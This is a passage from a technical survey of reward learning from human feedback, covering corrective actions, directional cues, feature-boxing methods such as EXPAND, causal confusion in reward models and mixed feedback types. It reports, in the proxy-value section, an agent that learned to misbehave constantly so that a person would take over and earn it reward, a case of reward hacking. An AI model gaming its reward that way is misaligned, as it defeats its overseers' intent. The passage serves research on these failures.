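The robot example suggests one reason why counterfactual states gave weaker results. If the trainer says "that would be fine if the floor were dry", the robot raises its prediction for going straight on a dry floor. But it learns no more about the wet junction than it would from a plain "bad", and it tries the stairs there next. The extra information helps only when the robot reaches a dry junction. In CartPole, a state is a set of positions and speeds, and the agent may never reach the combination in the counterfactual.

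A counterfactual state can still convey things that a counterfactual action can't. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), a robot arm repeats the same movement while a person rearranges the scene until the movement becomes acceptable. Someone who drags the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the cup next to the laptop and makes its path longer, so the robot can't tell which of these changes mattered. If the person moves the laptop instead, only the arm's distance from the laptop changes.

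In one test, the robot had to avoid a laptop but not the harmless cup beside it. None of four models learned to avoid the laptop specifically when trained on corrections to the arm. When trained on edits to the scene, one model learned something close to the true preference, two learned to avoid too wide an area, and the fourth failed. The successful model used hand-built descriptions of where each object lay relative to the robot's gripper. Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections and edits themselves, and a study with other users is still to come.

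The system can also come up with the counterfactual state for the person. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023), it shows people a counterfactual and asks for feedback on it. A delivery robot could show the same corridor with a dry floor and ask whether going straight would be all right there.

### People who name the right action

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Karalus and Lindner's tests using human trainers. The most closely related method that has been tested with human trainers is ICoPro, from *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024). It is designed for agents that already have a rough reward. The trainer watches a recorded stretch of behaviour, picks a state in which the agent chose badly and names a better action. Training then raises that action's Q-value until it exceeds all the others by a set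 margin. For example, if the trainer names turning right, which has a Q-value of 5, and the next highest is 4.5 for going straight, a margin of 1 gives a loss of 4.5 + 1 − 5 = 0.5. The loss depends only on the order of the Q-values and the distance between them, so this works whatever the scale of the rewards. The agent also continues to learn from the rough reward, which spreads the effect of each correction to other states.

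In most of the tests, simulated trainers built from trained agents corrected at most 1% of the agent's steps. In the Atari game Boxing, with the larger of two correction budgets, training on the reward alone scored 2, the better of two methods using only corrections scored 25, and ICoPro scored 62, close to the simulated trainer's 66. ICoPro performed well as long as fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random. When half were random, it could clearly outperform the trainer that corrected it, because the reward made up for the bad corrections.

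The test with people was small and used 500 human corrections per task. In Pong, where a positive score means winning, ICoPro scored 7.8, while an agent that only imitated the corrections scored −11.3. In a driving game, the human-trained car learned to overtake at high speed, which training on the reward alone had never produced, although it still crashed in 22% of runs, compared with 41% for the imitator. The results show that people's corrections are good enough to learn from. Jiang and colleagues didn't have anyone train the same agent with good or bad marks, so the study doesn't show whether corrections work better than marks from the same people.

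People can also take the controls. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, had people supervise agents in several simulators and in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and intervene whenever an agent did badly. The system stores the person's action a_h as well as the action a_n that the agent was about to take, and fits Q-values to both:

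$$L = \big(Q(s,a_h) - 1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_n) + 1\big)^2$$

This is almost the same as the first two parts of Karalus and Lindner's loss, but here the person's action is the one that happened and the agent's is the counterfactual. When nobody intervenes, the agent has no such labels, so it treats the reward as zero and sets an action's value to γ times the best value available in the next state. This gradually spreads the +1s and −1s to earlier decisions.

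The numbers given to the person's and the agent's actions have to be values, not rewards. An ordinary learner needs to know which state follows an action to work out its long-term value, and nobody knows where the agent's action would have led. If the numbers were rewards, the learner could use only the +1 for the person's actions. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the agent learned to misbehave constantly so that the person would take over and earn it the reward. With their own loss, agents learned faster than TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and participants found the method easier to use than other human-in-the-loop methods.

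Fixed values of +1 and −1 have a drawback when there is also a real reward, because the agent's Q-values then have to fit two scales at once. TAMER avoids this conflict because it predicts only the trainer's marks. Jiang and colleagues adapted the fixed-value loss to their own setting, and in Boxing it scored 8 without the game's reward and 13 with it, far below ICoPro's 62. But the loss was designed for a person who takes over during the run, not for comments on a recording.

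Advice can also come before the agent acts. This spares the agent the mistake, but it may never find a better action than the one the adviser recommends. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) compared this kind of advice with feedback on past actions. Twenty students with no experience of machine learning trained an agent in Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Ten of them marked the agent's last action as right or wrong, and ten told it to go left or right next. The students who gave advice were more accurate, gave feedback at almost twice as large a share of their opportunities, and were more confident in their feedback.

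This is some evidence that people don't mind naming actions. But the task made it easy, because Bignold and colleagues had explained the best strategy to everyone beforehand and there were only two directions to choose from. The study therefore doesn't test Knox and Stone's case of a trainer who can see a failure but doesn't know how to fix it. The statistics are also weak. For the questionnaire, Bignold and colleagues counted a difference as significant up to p = 0.1146, which is the p-value of one of their results.

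### Giving a direction instead of an action

Many robots choose from a continuous range of speeds or angles. A trainer who sees the delivery robot driving too fast on a wet floor may not know that the right speed is 0.4 metres per second, but can easily say "slower". *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2022) compares such feedback to a tennis coach telling a pupil to change the angle of a stroke slightly, and notes that it lets people teach a task they couldn't demonstrate well.

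Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar developed an early method of this kind, which uses corrective advice. They also called it COACH, but it is unrelated to the COACH of MacGlashan and colleagues. The trainer gives only the direction of the error. A second model, trained on the trainer's past advice, estimates the size of the error in each state, so that repeated calls of "slower" produce larger changes than a mixture of "slower" and "faster". The system then shifts the policy's action by the estimated amount.

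The method needs a fairly simple policy, and a trainer has to be there to give each direction. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, remove both limits by training a neural network φ to predict the trainer's cues. If *h* is the direction the trainer gives for action *a* in state *s*, and ε is a fixed step size, training minimises

$$\|\phi(s,a) - \varepsilon h\|^2$$

The agent can then correct itself without the trainer. It proposes an action a₀, replaces it with a₁ = a₀ + φ(s, a₀), and repeats this until the changes are very small or it reaches a maximum number of steps. During training, the agent uses these corrected actions in every second run and explores freely in the others.

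The two main tasks were a simulated billiards game and a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without collisions. In both, the agent earned reward only for succeeding. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 cues cut training time by about a third, and good or bad marks needed about five times as many labels for the same effect. In the walking task, the agent learned almost nothing on its own, but 350 to 500 cues were enough to train it, while marks took almost ten times as many labels. Demonstrations needed only 50 to 100 labels in the walking task but were no better than cues in billiards.

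The five-fold gap in billiards is about what the bit count predicts. The simulated trainer called a shot good if it was within 5° of the right direction, so a random shot was called good only one time in 36. Being told whether a shot was good therefore gives 0.18 bits on average, while being told "left" or "right" gives about 1 bit. In the walking task, "good" covered 20° either side, so the same calculation gives 0.5 bits per mark and predicts only a two-fold gap, but the actual gap was nearly ten-fold. The bit count ignores how easily a learner can use a cue's information about which way to go next.

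Simulated trainers gave all the feedback in these comparisons. In a further experiment, Schiavi and colleagues gave 500 cues themselves in less than 40 minutes, or just under five seconds per cue. A policy trained on these cues guided a real robot through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. The researchers didn't time themselves giving marks or demonstrations, and as experts who knew how the method works, they were not typical trainers.

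Cues work best for small corrections. When Schiavi and colleagues rotated the readings of the robot's distance sensor by 15°, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 cues brought it back to 82%. In a new building with doorways and narrow corridors, cues didn't help. The robot's success rate fell from 68% before training to 65% with cues that could turn it by up to 60°, and to 61% with cues that had no such limit. When a path planner corrected the robot directly, also without the limit, the success rate was 93%, so better actions existed but were too different from the robot's own for the learned cues to reach.

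*BEE* (2026) applies a related idea to real robots. It keeps both the movement a large control model proposed and the person's correction, and trains another model to predict the difference. According to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), corrections give the learner more information about the right policy than marks do, but make it depend more on human supervision and less on its own exploration.

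### When the person's choice is evidence

All of these methods treat the action a person names as the one to copy, or at least to move towards. Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, instead treat it as a clue to something the agent can't see. In their invented example, a physician decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The physician knows the patient's steroid level, mood and financial situation, but for privacy reasons the agent knows only the steroid level. The physician's decisions are bad, in fact worse than chance. The chances that the patient is healthy after a visit, averaged over mood and finances, follow from the paper's probabilities:

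| Steroid level | Either treatment, chosen without advice | The physician's choice | The opposite of the physician's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 25% | 85% |
| High | 45% | 15% | 75% |

The drug looks as good as no drug to an agent that sees only the steroid level, so the agent can only guess, even with a perfect model of the disease. Mood and finances determine which treatment is better, and they also determine what the physician wants to do. They lead the physician to choose the worse treatment, so an agent that knows this can use the physician's choice to identify the better treatment and select it every time.

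Zhang and Bareinboim call this a counterfactual agent. At each step it learns the action x′ that the person intends, and asks what would happen if it took action x instead. For a single decision it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y_x \mid s, x'\,]$$

where Y_x is the reward that would follow from x. The word "counterfactual" here has its causal meaning. The person only reveals an intention, and the agent works out the alternative. For a series of decisions, the agent can treat the intention as part of the state and use ordinary planning methods, provided the hidden factors don't carry over from one visit to the next. If they do, it has to keep track of what it believes about them, which is harder.

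Such an agent provably never does worse than one without advice, because it has all the same information plus the advice, which it can always ignore. The two do equally well if the person's decision depends only on things the agent can see. An adviser's value therefore depends on what they notice, and even an accurate adviser may add nothing. A porter who can see wet patches that the robot's floor sensor misses is useful even if the porter chooses a poor route. But a TAMER agent that took the porter's routes as counterfactual actions would learn to copy the poor choice.

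In simulations, the counterfactual agent earned an average reward of 79, compared with 50 for an agent that learned without advice, 49 for random treatment and 19 for the physician. It needed about 25 episodes to learn how the advice related to the outcomes, or two if it started with 5,000 records of the physician's earlier decisions. The physician was simulated, and a real one might not err so consistently. If physicians noticed that the system kept reversing their decisions, they could start stating the opposite of what they wanted, and the agent would then reverse good advice until it learned the new pattern.

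## Pointing out what mattered in a decision

Suppose the cleaners in the delivery robot's building put out a yellow sign whenever they mop. Every time the trainer says "bad" about a wet floor, a yellow sign is also in view. A reward that penalises wet floors and one that penalises yellow signs both fit these marks perfectly. "You should have gone right" doesn't separate the two either, because turning right avoids both the water and the sign. But if a pipe leaks overnight and nobody has put out a sign, a robot that learned to avoid signs will drive through the puddle.

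Researchers call it causal confusion when a learner relies on something that accompanies success or failure without causing it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses "reward confusion" for causal confusion that occurs while a system learns a reward. Reward models for language models can also come to depend on such features, for example the length or style of an answer, according to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026).

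### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how much damage this can do in three simulated robot tasks, each with a known true reward. They trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of runs, which a simulated trainer made using the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

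| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score, so the fault lay in the reward rather than in the reinforcement learning.

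In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. Fast joint movement had been slightly correlated with high reward in the training runs, and no run had included spinning fast enough to show that rewarding speed was a mistake. In the feeding task, the spoon had nearly always approached the mouth from the front in training. The reward model learned to favour a low value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's position, instead of a short distance between them. If positions in front of the face are positive, that value keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the patient's head, which is where the robot tried to take it.

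High test accuracy didn't reveal the problem because the test comparisons came from the same sort of runs as the training data. Some models with 99.5% accuracy even produced worse policies than models with 98.5%. More comparisons of the same sort wouldn't necessarily help, since the sign and the water would still appear together. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, improved performance almost in proportion to the number removed. Tien and colleagues suggest asking people which features are irrelevant, when they know.

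### EXPAND: a mark with boxes

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced EXPAND, a system that collects this kind of feedback. The trainer watches a recording of a recent run, marks actions as good or bad, and draws boxes around the objects that matter for the decision. Object-detection software proposes boxes and tracks them from frame to frame, so the trainer often only has to delete the irrelevant ones. The agent uses a neural network to estimate Q-values from the screen image, and it learns from both the trainer's feedback and the game's ordinary reward.

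The marks enter training through what Guan and colleagues call an advantage loss. Their agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value, so an action's advantage is zero if it is the agent's first choice and negative otherwise. If the trainer calls action *a* good, the loss is the amount by which it falls short of the first choice:

$$L_{\text{good}} = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)$$

If the trainer calls the agent's first choice bad, the loss is

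$$L_{\text{bad}} = Q(s,a) - \Big(\max_{a' \neq a} Q(s,a') - m\Big)$$

where *m* is a small margin, set to 0.05. A "bad" for any other action has no effect, because the agent already prefers something else.

Suppose the delivery robot's Q-values at the wet junction are 0.60 for going straight, 0.50 for going right and 0.10 for going left. Marking going straight as "bad" gives a loss of 0.60 − (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.15, and marking going right as "good" gives a loss of 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. Unlike COACH, EXPAND treats a mark as a lasting judgement about the action, so it doesn't suit a trainer whose praise fades as the robot improves.

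The boxes determine which parts of the image stay sharp. Let *x* be the image, G(x) a blurred copy, and *M* a mask that is 1 inside the boxes and 0 elsewhere. With ⊙ for multiplication pixel by pixel, the altered image is

$$f(x) = M \odot x + (1-M) \odot G(x)$$

A pixel with brightness 200 and blurred value 120 stays at 200 inside a box and becomes 120 outside. (The paper's formula swaps *M* and 1 − *M*, which would blur the boxed objects, but its text describes the version given here.) EXPAND makes five such images from each marked image, using blurs of different widths and strengths.

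Each blurred image is a counterfactual state. By boxing only the wet floor and the two corridors, the trainer implies that the right action would have been the same if the posters on the wall had looked different. The blurred image shows roughly that situation, so the trainer's mark still applies. EXPAND changes only details that don't matter and keeps the mark, whereas in Karalus and Lindner's counterfactual states the trainer changes something that matters, such as the wetness of the floor, and the mark changes with it. However, the trainer never sees or judges EXPAND's blurred images, so the quality of the extra judgements depends on how well the boxes were drawn.

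EXPAND uses the blurred images in two ways. It applies the advantage loss to them as well as to the original, and it adds an invariance loss, which penalises any change in the Q-values between the two:

$$L_I = \frac{1}{g\,n}\sum_{i,\,a}\big|Q(f_i(s),a) - Q(s,a)\big|$$

The loss is the average change over all *g* blurred images and all *n* actions. If the Q-value for going right falls from 0.50 to 0.30 when the posters are blurred, the network must have been using the posters, and it can reduce the loss by no longer using them. The total feedback loss is the advantage loss plus 0.1 times the invariance loss.

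This second loss is stricter than what the trainer implied, because it holds the Q-values of all the actions fixed, including their size. It is also looser in one respect, since a blurred yellow sign is still a pale smear in roughly the same place and a network could go on using it. Guan and colleagues chose blurring because it adds nothing new to the picture, whereas a black patch might look like an object in some games.

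### What the boxes added

Guan and colleagues ran most of their tests with a simulated trainer. Already trained agents supplied the marks, and hand-written programs drew the boxes. They tested on five tasks, each with five random seeds: Pixel-Taxi, in which a taxi must collect the right passenger on a small grid, and versions of the Atari games Pong, Asterix, Enduro and Montezuma's Revenge.

In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, EXPAND reached a nearly optimal policy with about 35% fewer samples than methods that used only the marks. The agent received feedback at fixed intervals, so it needed both fewer game steps and less feedback. In Enduro, EXPAND needed 80,000 samples to score consistently above 60, compared with 120,000 for an agent based on TAMER. In Montezuma's Revenge, EXPAND only matched a version of itself that had the marks but no boxes.

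EXPAND's gains came from the information in the boxes, not from the extra data that five blurred copies of every image provide. When Guan and colleagues blurred or cropped images without regard to the boxes, performance did not improve, and on some tasks it got worse. EXPAND also worked better when it used the blurred images in both ways than when it used them in only one.

A more direct way to use the boxes is to train the network to attend to the same places as the trainer. The version Guan and colleagues tested failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks. They suspect that matching the trainer's attention conflicted with seeking reward.

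None of these tests separated features that usually appear together, like the sign and the water. The agents were tested on the same games they trained on, so the results show faster learning, but not that the boxes prevented the kind of failure Tien and colleagues found. The simulated boxes were also unusually good because their programmers knew which objects mattered in each game.

In a small test, three graduate students trained agents to play Enduro, with three runs per method and at most 30 minutes of interaction per run. They gave an average of 2,026 pairs of marks and explanations with EXPAND, compared with 2,405 marks without boxes. Agents trained with EXPAND learned clearly better, and Guan and colleagues conclude that the explanations took little extra effort.

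The paper doesn't make clear whether these numbers are totals of key presses or of frames. A total of 2,026 in 30 minutes would mean one pair every 0.9 seconds, which is hardly possible if each was a separate judgement with its own boxes. But the system also applied each judgement to all the frames shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier. If the video ran at 20 frames a second, that is 36 frames, so about 56 judgements would produce 2,026 labelled frames. If the paper counted frames, the 16% difference is weak evidence of how much extra work each judgement took, and so of when the boxes are worth the time they take. The detection software had also highlighted the cars and lanes beforehand, and it might do much worse in a cluttered office.

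Eye tracking could remove even the work of correcting boxes. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving. They wanted to prevent mistakes such as a car learning to brake when its own dashboard brake light is on, because the two always coincide in the recordings. For each frame, their system makes a map of the gaze points from that moment and from shortly before and after, then trains the network's activity to match the map.

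The same kind of attention matching failed for Guan and colleagues, but it worked here. The improvement over plain imitation was 179% larger than that of rival methods in the Atari games and 76% larger in driving. A likely reason for the difference is that these agents only imitated recorded actions, so the attention target could not disrupt a search for reward. The mathematical argument for the method assumes that irrelevant objects never affect a person's gaze, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that even experts get distracted.

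### Asking which feature decided

If the reward is a weighted sum of features that people understand, the trainer can name a feature and needn't draw anything. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two simulated drives, asked which they preferred, and then asked which feature was most responsible for the difference. They treat the answer as a choice, in the same way as the comparison itself. If Δ_f is the difference between the two runs on feature *f*, and w_f is that feature's weight, the probability that the person names it is

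$$P(f \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_f |\Delta_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\, w_i |\Delta_i|}}$$

A feature is therefore a likely answer if it matters to the person and the runs differ on it. (The formula suits features the person wants more of, so "wetness" would have to become "dryness".)

In the earlier example, the trainer's weights are 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for dryness, and the robot considers these weights and the reverse equally likely. Routes A and B differ by 2 points on each feature. With β = 1, "B is better" raises the probability of the true weights from 50% to 77%, and adding "because of the dryness" raises it to 92%. The reason here gives exactly as much information as a second, independent comparison, but it can give more when there are more features. The driving task had seven, so a reliable reason could give up to log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, while a comparison gives at most one.

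Ten students each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with the extra question. In new driving situations, they chose the behaviour learned from the richer answers 74% of the time. Basu and colleagues matched the number of queries, but each richer query contained two questions, so part of the advantage may come from asking more questions.

Their pilot study suggests that asking people for a reason can also improve their comparisons. The estimated β for these comparisons was 1.6 without the question and 5.65 with it. At these values, a person would choose an option that is better by one point 83% of the time without the question and 99.6% of the time with it. Thinking about reasons may have made people more careful. But when the system was going to ask for a reason, it also picked pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

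*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024) also uses what the person leaves out. Someone choosing between two mushrooms says which they prefer, which is better on each feature, and which features mattered. The system treats every feature they didn't mention as irrelevant, swaps the values of one or more of those features between the mushrooms, and keeps the preference. If a person prefers a light green mushroom to a heavy brown one because of its colour, the system adds a comparison in which they prefer a heavy green one to a light brown one. If the mushrooms differ on all six features and the person mentions only one, this gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 extra comparisons. As with EXPAND's blurred images, the person's feedback implies these counterfactuals, but the person never judges them.

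With simulated trainers, this method needed fewer comparisons than the others to learn an accurate reward, especially when only one of the six features mattered. The result held with 36 people recruited online, 12 for each type of question. The researchers gave these people a scoring rule and taught them to apply it, so the study shows that people can report which parts of a known rule matter. It leaves open the harder question of whether people can report what matters in their own preferences.

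The 12 people who answered all the questions did not take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, and were no more frustrated. The group that judged each feature but did not say which ones mattered did take longer, although it had less to do than those who answered all the questions. Differences between the people in such small groups could easily explain this.

### Using a reason to separate causes

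People don't always think in terms of a list of features, and a robot may not have one. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, accept a reason as an ordinary sentence. Their method, ReCouPLe, represents a run as a vector φ and uses a language model to turn the reason into another vector ψ. It then splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

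$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

Each part contributes to the reward, and training requires the first part's contribution to explain the preference. The stricter of two versions also requires the second part's contribution to be about equal for the two runs. If the trainer prefers a route "because the floor is dry", the model can't use the yellow sign to explain the preference, as long as the sign is in the second part.

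Here Hwang and colleagues did break the misleading link. A simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in each training task the larger cube always had the same colour. They then swapped the colours. In one picking task, with camera images as input and training on two tasks, a reward model without reasons chose the right run only 17% of the time after the swap, because it had mostly learned to prefer a colour. Adding the reason as an extra prediction task raised this to 29%, and the stricter version of ReCouPLe reached 71%. With four training tasks, the figures were 53%, 81% and 96%.

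So the results depend heavily on how the system uses a reason and on variety in training, where the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others. The trainer needn't always give a reason. In a version of the picking task without images, giving reasons for a quarter of the comparisons led to 78% accuracy after the swap, compared with 54% for ordinary comparisons in that task alone. A program produced all the preferences and reasons in these tests, and the reason in the cube tasks was always that the cube was larger. Real trainers would be much less consistent.

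### Asking what should make no difference

A system can also ask the trainer directly which features are irrelevant. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, which Andi Peng and others published in 2023, does this after a robot has failed in a new setting. Suppose a household robot can fetch ceramic mugs but crashes when fetching a glass one. The user demonstrates the task once. The system then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act as the user did, and finds that the robot would have succeeded if the mug had been ceramic. It shows the user the failed run and the hypothetical successful one, and asks whether the material should matter. If the user says no, the system makes copies of the demonstration with mugs of every known material and trains the robot on them.

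Showing the successful run matters because people are bad at guessing why a robot failed. In a pilot with five people who saw only failures, nobody identified the relevant features better than chance. In the main study, with 20 people and three simulated tasks, participants who saw the counterfactual runs were significantly better at identifying what had changed, particularly in the task with the most shapes and colours. A program supplied the demonstrations that a user would normally give.

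EXPAND relies on people to point out what matters, but they only have to know what matters for the task. In a driving task, anyone who can drive knows which cars and lanes matter. Explaining a robot's failure, by contrast, requires knowing what its network reacts to, and a person may never think of a mug's material as a possible cause.

In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a person demonstrates a movement and adds an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop", and a language model marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training adds random noise to the other numbers and penalises any resulting change in the reward, much as EXPAND penalises changes in Q-values after blurring. If the instruction is only "stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding. The method did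 up to 15% better than earlier ways of combining language and demonstrations, with as little as about a fifth of the data.

### When the marked feature is wrong or incomplete

In EXPAND, boxing too much does less harm than boxing too little. If the trainer boxes the posters as well as the wet floor, the posters stay sharp, and the robot learns no more about them than it would from a plain mark. If the trainer boxes the floor but forgets a person walking towards the robot, the robot learns from the blurred images that people make no difference to where it should drive. A trainer should therefore box anything that might matter, although boxing the whole screen would reduce EXPAND to plain marks.

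Omissions are especially harmful in the method of Peng and colleagues because it treats not mentioning a feature as evidence that the feature didn't matter to the choice. Someone who prefers a route because it is dry and quiet might mention only that it is quiet. The system would then record that they prefer a quiet wet route to a noisy dry one, which may be false. To limit such errors, the method swaps only values that appeared in that comparison and doesn't assume that dryness never matters.

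People also make mistakes when they judge a feature that somebody else has pointed out. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, participants whose goal depended on the changed feature, such as going only to the blue object, correctly said 79% of the time that it mattered. In the remaining cases, training on the altered copies could teach the robot to ignore a distinction its user needs.

The harm from a wrong mark depends partly on whether the system can overrule it. The simplest way to use a mask is to delete everything marked irrelevant, but if that wrongly removes a laptop's position, the robot can never learn to avoid the laptop. *Masked IRL* uses a penalty instead, so demonstrations that clearly avoid the laptop can outweigh a faulty mask. EXPAND's invariance loss is also a penalty, and the game's reward can help correct mistakes, but Guan and colleagues didn't test how many wrong boxes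 the agent could tolerate.

As with other feedback, random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. When Basu and colleagues simulated people who named features more and more randomly, learning slowed towards the speed of learning from comparisons alone. Letting people say "I don't know" also helped. In one simulated case, it raised the probability the robot gave to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8.

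Some errors remain even if the trainer marks everything correctly. In the feeding task, the spoon and the mouth were the right things to mark, but the reward model combined their positions incorrectly, and drawing boxes around both would not have fixed that. A trainer also can't usefully point to something the robot doesn't perceive. When Tien and colleagues left the food out of the reward model's input, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. Its success rate was 4%, compared with 97% when the input included the food.

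Relevance can also depend on the situation. Ngui and colleagues tested a preference that a robot arm should avoid a laptop only when it is carrying an open cup. To teach this, they had to supply both examples of moving away from the laptop and an equal number of examples with a closed cup, in which the distance from the laptop made no difference. Two of their models then learned almost perfectly to ignore the laptop when the cup was closed, while an older method with no information about the cup treated both cases alike.

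## Training a reward model on corrections, demonstrations and descriptions

A trainer might rate one run, correct the next and then remark that wet floors are dangerous. Most of the methods described so far can use only one of these kinds of feedback, but a reward model can learn from all three if the system converts each piece into either a number to predict or a pair of runs to rank.

### Two losses for many kinds of feedback

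If the feedback is a number *v* for a run ξ, the rewards r̂ that the model predicts for the steps of that run should add up to *v*. Training minimises the squared error:

$$L = \Big(v - \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} \hat r(s,a)\Big)^2$$

If the trainer rates a run 8 and the predictions add up to 6, the loss is 4, and training raises the predicted reward for every step in the run. The loss for a description is computed the same way, but its number applies to a kind of situation, such as driving on a wet floor, so the sum has only one term.

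If the feedback is that run ξ⁺ is better than run ξ⁻, the loss is the cross-entropy that Christiano and colleagues used for comparisons. With R̂ for a run's total predicted reward, it is

$$L = -\log P(\xi^+ \succ \xi^-) = \log\big(1 + e^{\hat R(\xi^-) - \hat R(\xi^+)}\big)$$

A correction fits this form because it implies that the corrected run is better than the original. Suppose the delivery robot goes straight ahead over the wet floor, and the trainer steers it to the right. If the model predicts a total reward of 2 for the original run and 1 for the corrected one, it assigns a probability of 0.27 to the corrected run being better, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the corrected run's total and lowers the original's. When the corrected run's total is 3 higher, the loss is 0.05.

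This conversion discards much of the information in the correction. The model would have received the same pair if the trainer had only watched both runs and preferred the one with the right turn. The trainer chose that turn from many possible movements, so it is probably better than most of them, but the pair shows only that it beats the original. The trainer also stepped in at a particular junction, but the loss depends only on each run's total reward. The pair also doesn't show whether the correction made a slight improvement or prevented a disaster.

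*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) recovers some of this information by making smoothly distorted copies of the corrected movement and training the reward model to rank the correction above both these copies and the original. This assumes that the trainer could have made those other movements and chose not to. An assumption of this kind raised the value of a correction from 0.74 to 1.9 bits in the earlier route example. If the trainer's push was clumsy, some of the distorted copies may be better than the correction, in which case the model learns the wrong order.

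A demonstration doesn't come with a worse run to compare it with, so the system has to generate one. Mehta and Losey again use distorted copies. The alternative is to pair the demonstration with random behaviour, which is almost certainly worse but also much easier to distinguish from the demonstration. A model trained on such pairs can learn to prefer a robot that drives smoothly to one that spins on the spot without learning anything about wet floors.

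Mehta and Losey tested whether mixing these types helps by having simulated trainers teach a robot arm to carry coffee close to a table or to keep it away from a laptop. Each trainer had six interactions. Using two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to better movements than using six interactions of any one type or three each of any two. Corrections alone, and corrections with demonstrations, were the next best. They attribute this to timing, since the trainer gave each correction after seeing the robot's latest attempt but gave all the demonstrations at the start.

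They also had 15 people teach a real robot arm, five for each of three tasks. Their method produced better movements than two rival methods in all three tasks, and better than a third rival in one. The rivals used fewer types of feedback and different learning algorithms, so the study doesn't show that combining types of feedback helped. Participants didn't find it significantly easier or harder to give feedback with one method than with another.

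### A benchmark with six kinds of simulated feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten environments. Six of the environments simulate bodies that have to run, walk, hop or swim, one has a robot arm that sweeps an object into place, and three are driving tasks. In each environment, they trained expert agents on the true reward and collected short segments of behaviour from different stages of training, so the data contained both bad and good runs. A program supplied all the feedback.

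| Feedback | What the program supplied | What the reward model learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, based on the segment's true return | Squared error |
| Comparison | Which of two segments had the higher true return | Better segment beats worse one |
| Correction | An expert agent's run from the same starting state | Expert's run beats the original |
| Demonstration | An expert agent's run | Expert's run beats random behaviour |
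| Description | The average true reward of a group of similar states and actions | Squared error |
| Descriptive preference | Which of two such groups had the higher average | Better group beats worse one |

Each dataset was based on 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, except for the two descriptive types, which used 10,000 groups formed by a clustering algorithm. Metz and colleagues made five datasets per environment, each with a different random seed. They trained a reward model on each type of feedback and then trained a new agent using only the predicted rewards.

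Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents. Among the exceptions was Swimmer, where demonstrations did best at training a chain of links to propel itself through a fluid. In three environments, agents trained on some types of feedback matched the expert agents, but in others, including Swimmer and the four-legged Ant, agents trained on the learned rewards did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Other types of feedback often did as well as or better than comparisons, the usual choice for training reward models.

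Metz and colleagues also measured how closely each learned reward correlated with the true one on new data. In the six tasks with moving bodies, the correlation was high for most types of feedback, but not for corrections and demonstrations. Correlation was a poor predictor of the agents' performance. In Humanoid, where a simulated person has to walk, agents came close to expert performance despite low correlations, particularly with demonstrations. In Ant, agents performed poorly even though the correlation was high.

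For example, suppose four routes have true returns of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a reward model predicts 4, 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is only 0.2, but a robot that maximises the prediction still takes the best route. If the model had predicted 3, 4, 2 and 1, the correlation would be 0.8 and the robot would take the wrong route. The robot's choice depends only on which route has the highest prediction, whereas correlation measures the fit across all four. Tien and colleagues had already found that accurate reward models can train bad policies. The Humanoid result shows that a good policy can also come from a reward model that seems inaccurate.

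### Noise, fewer items and averaging

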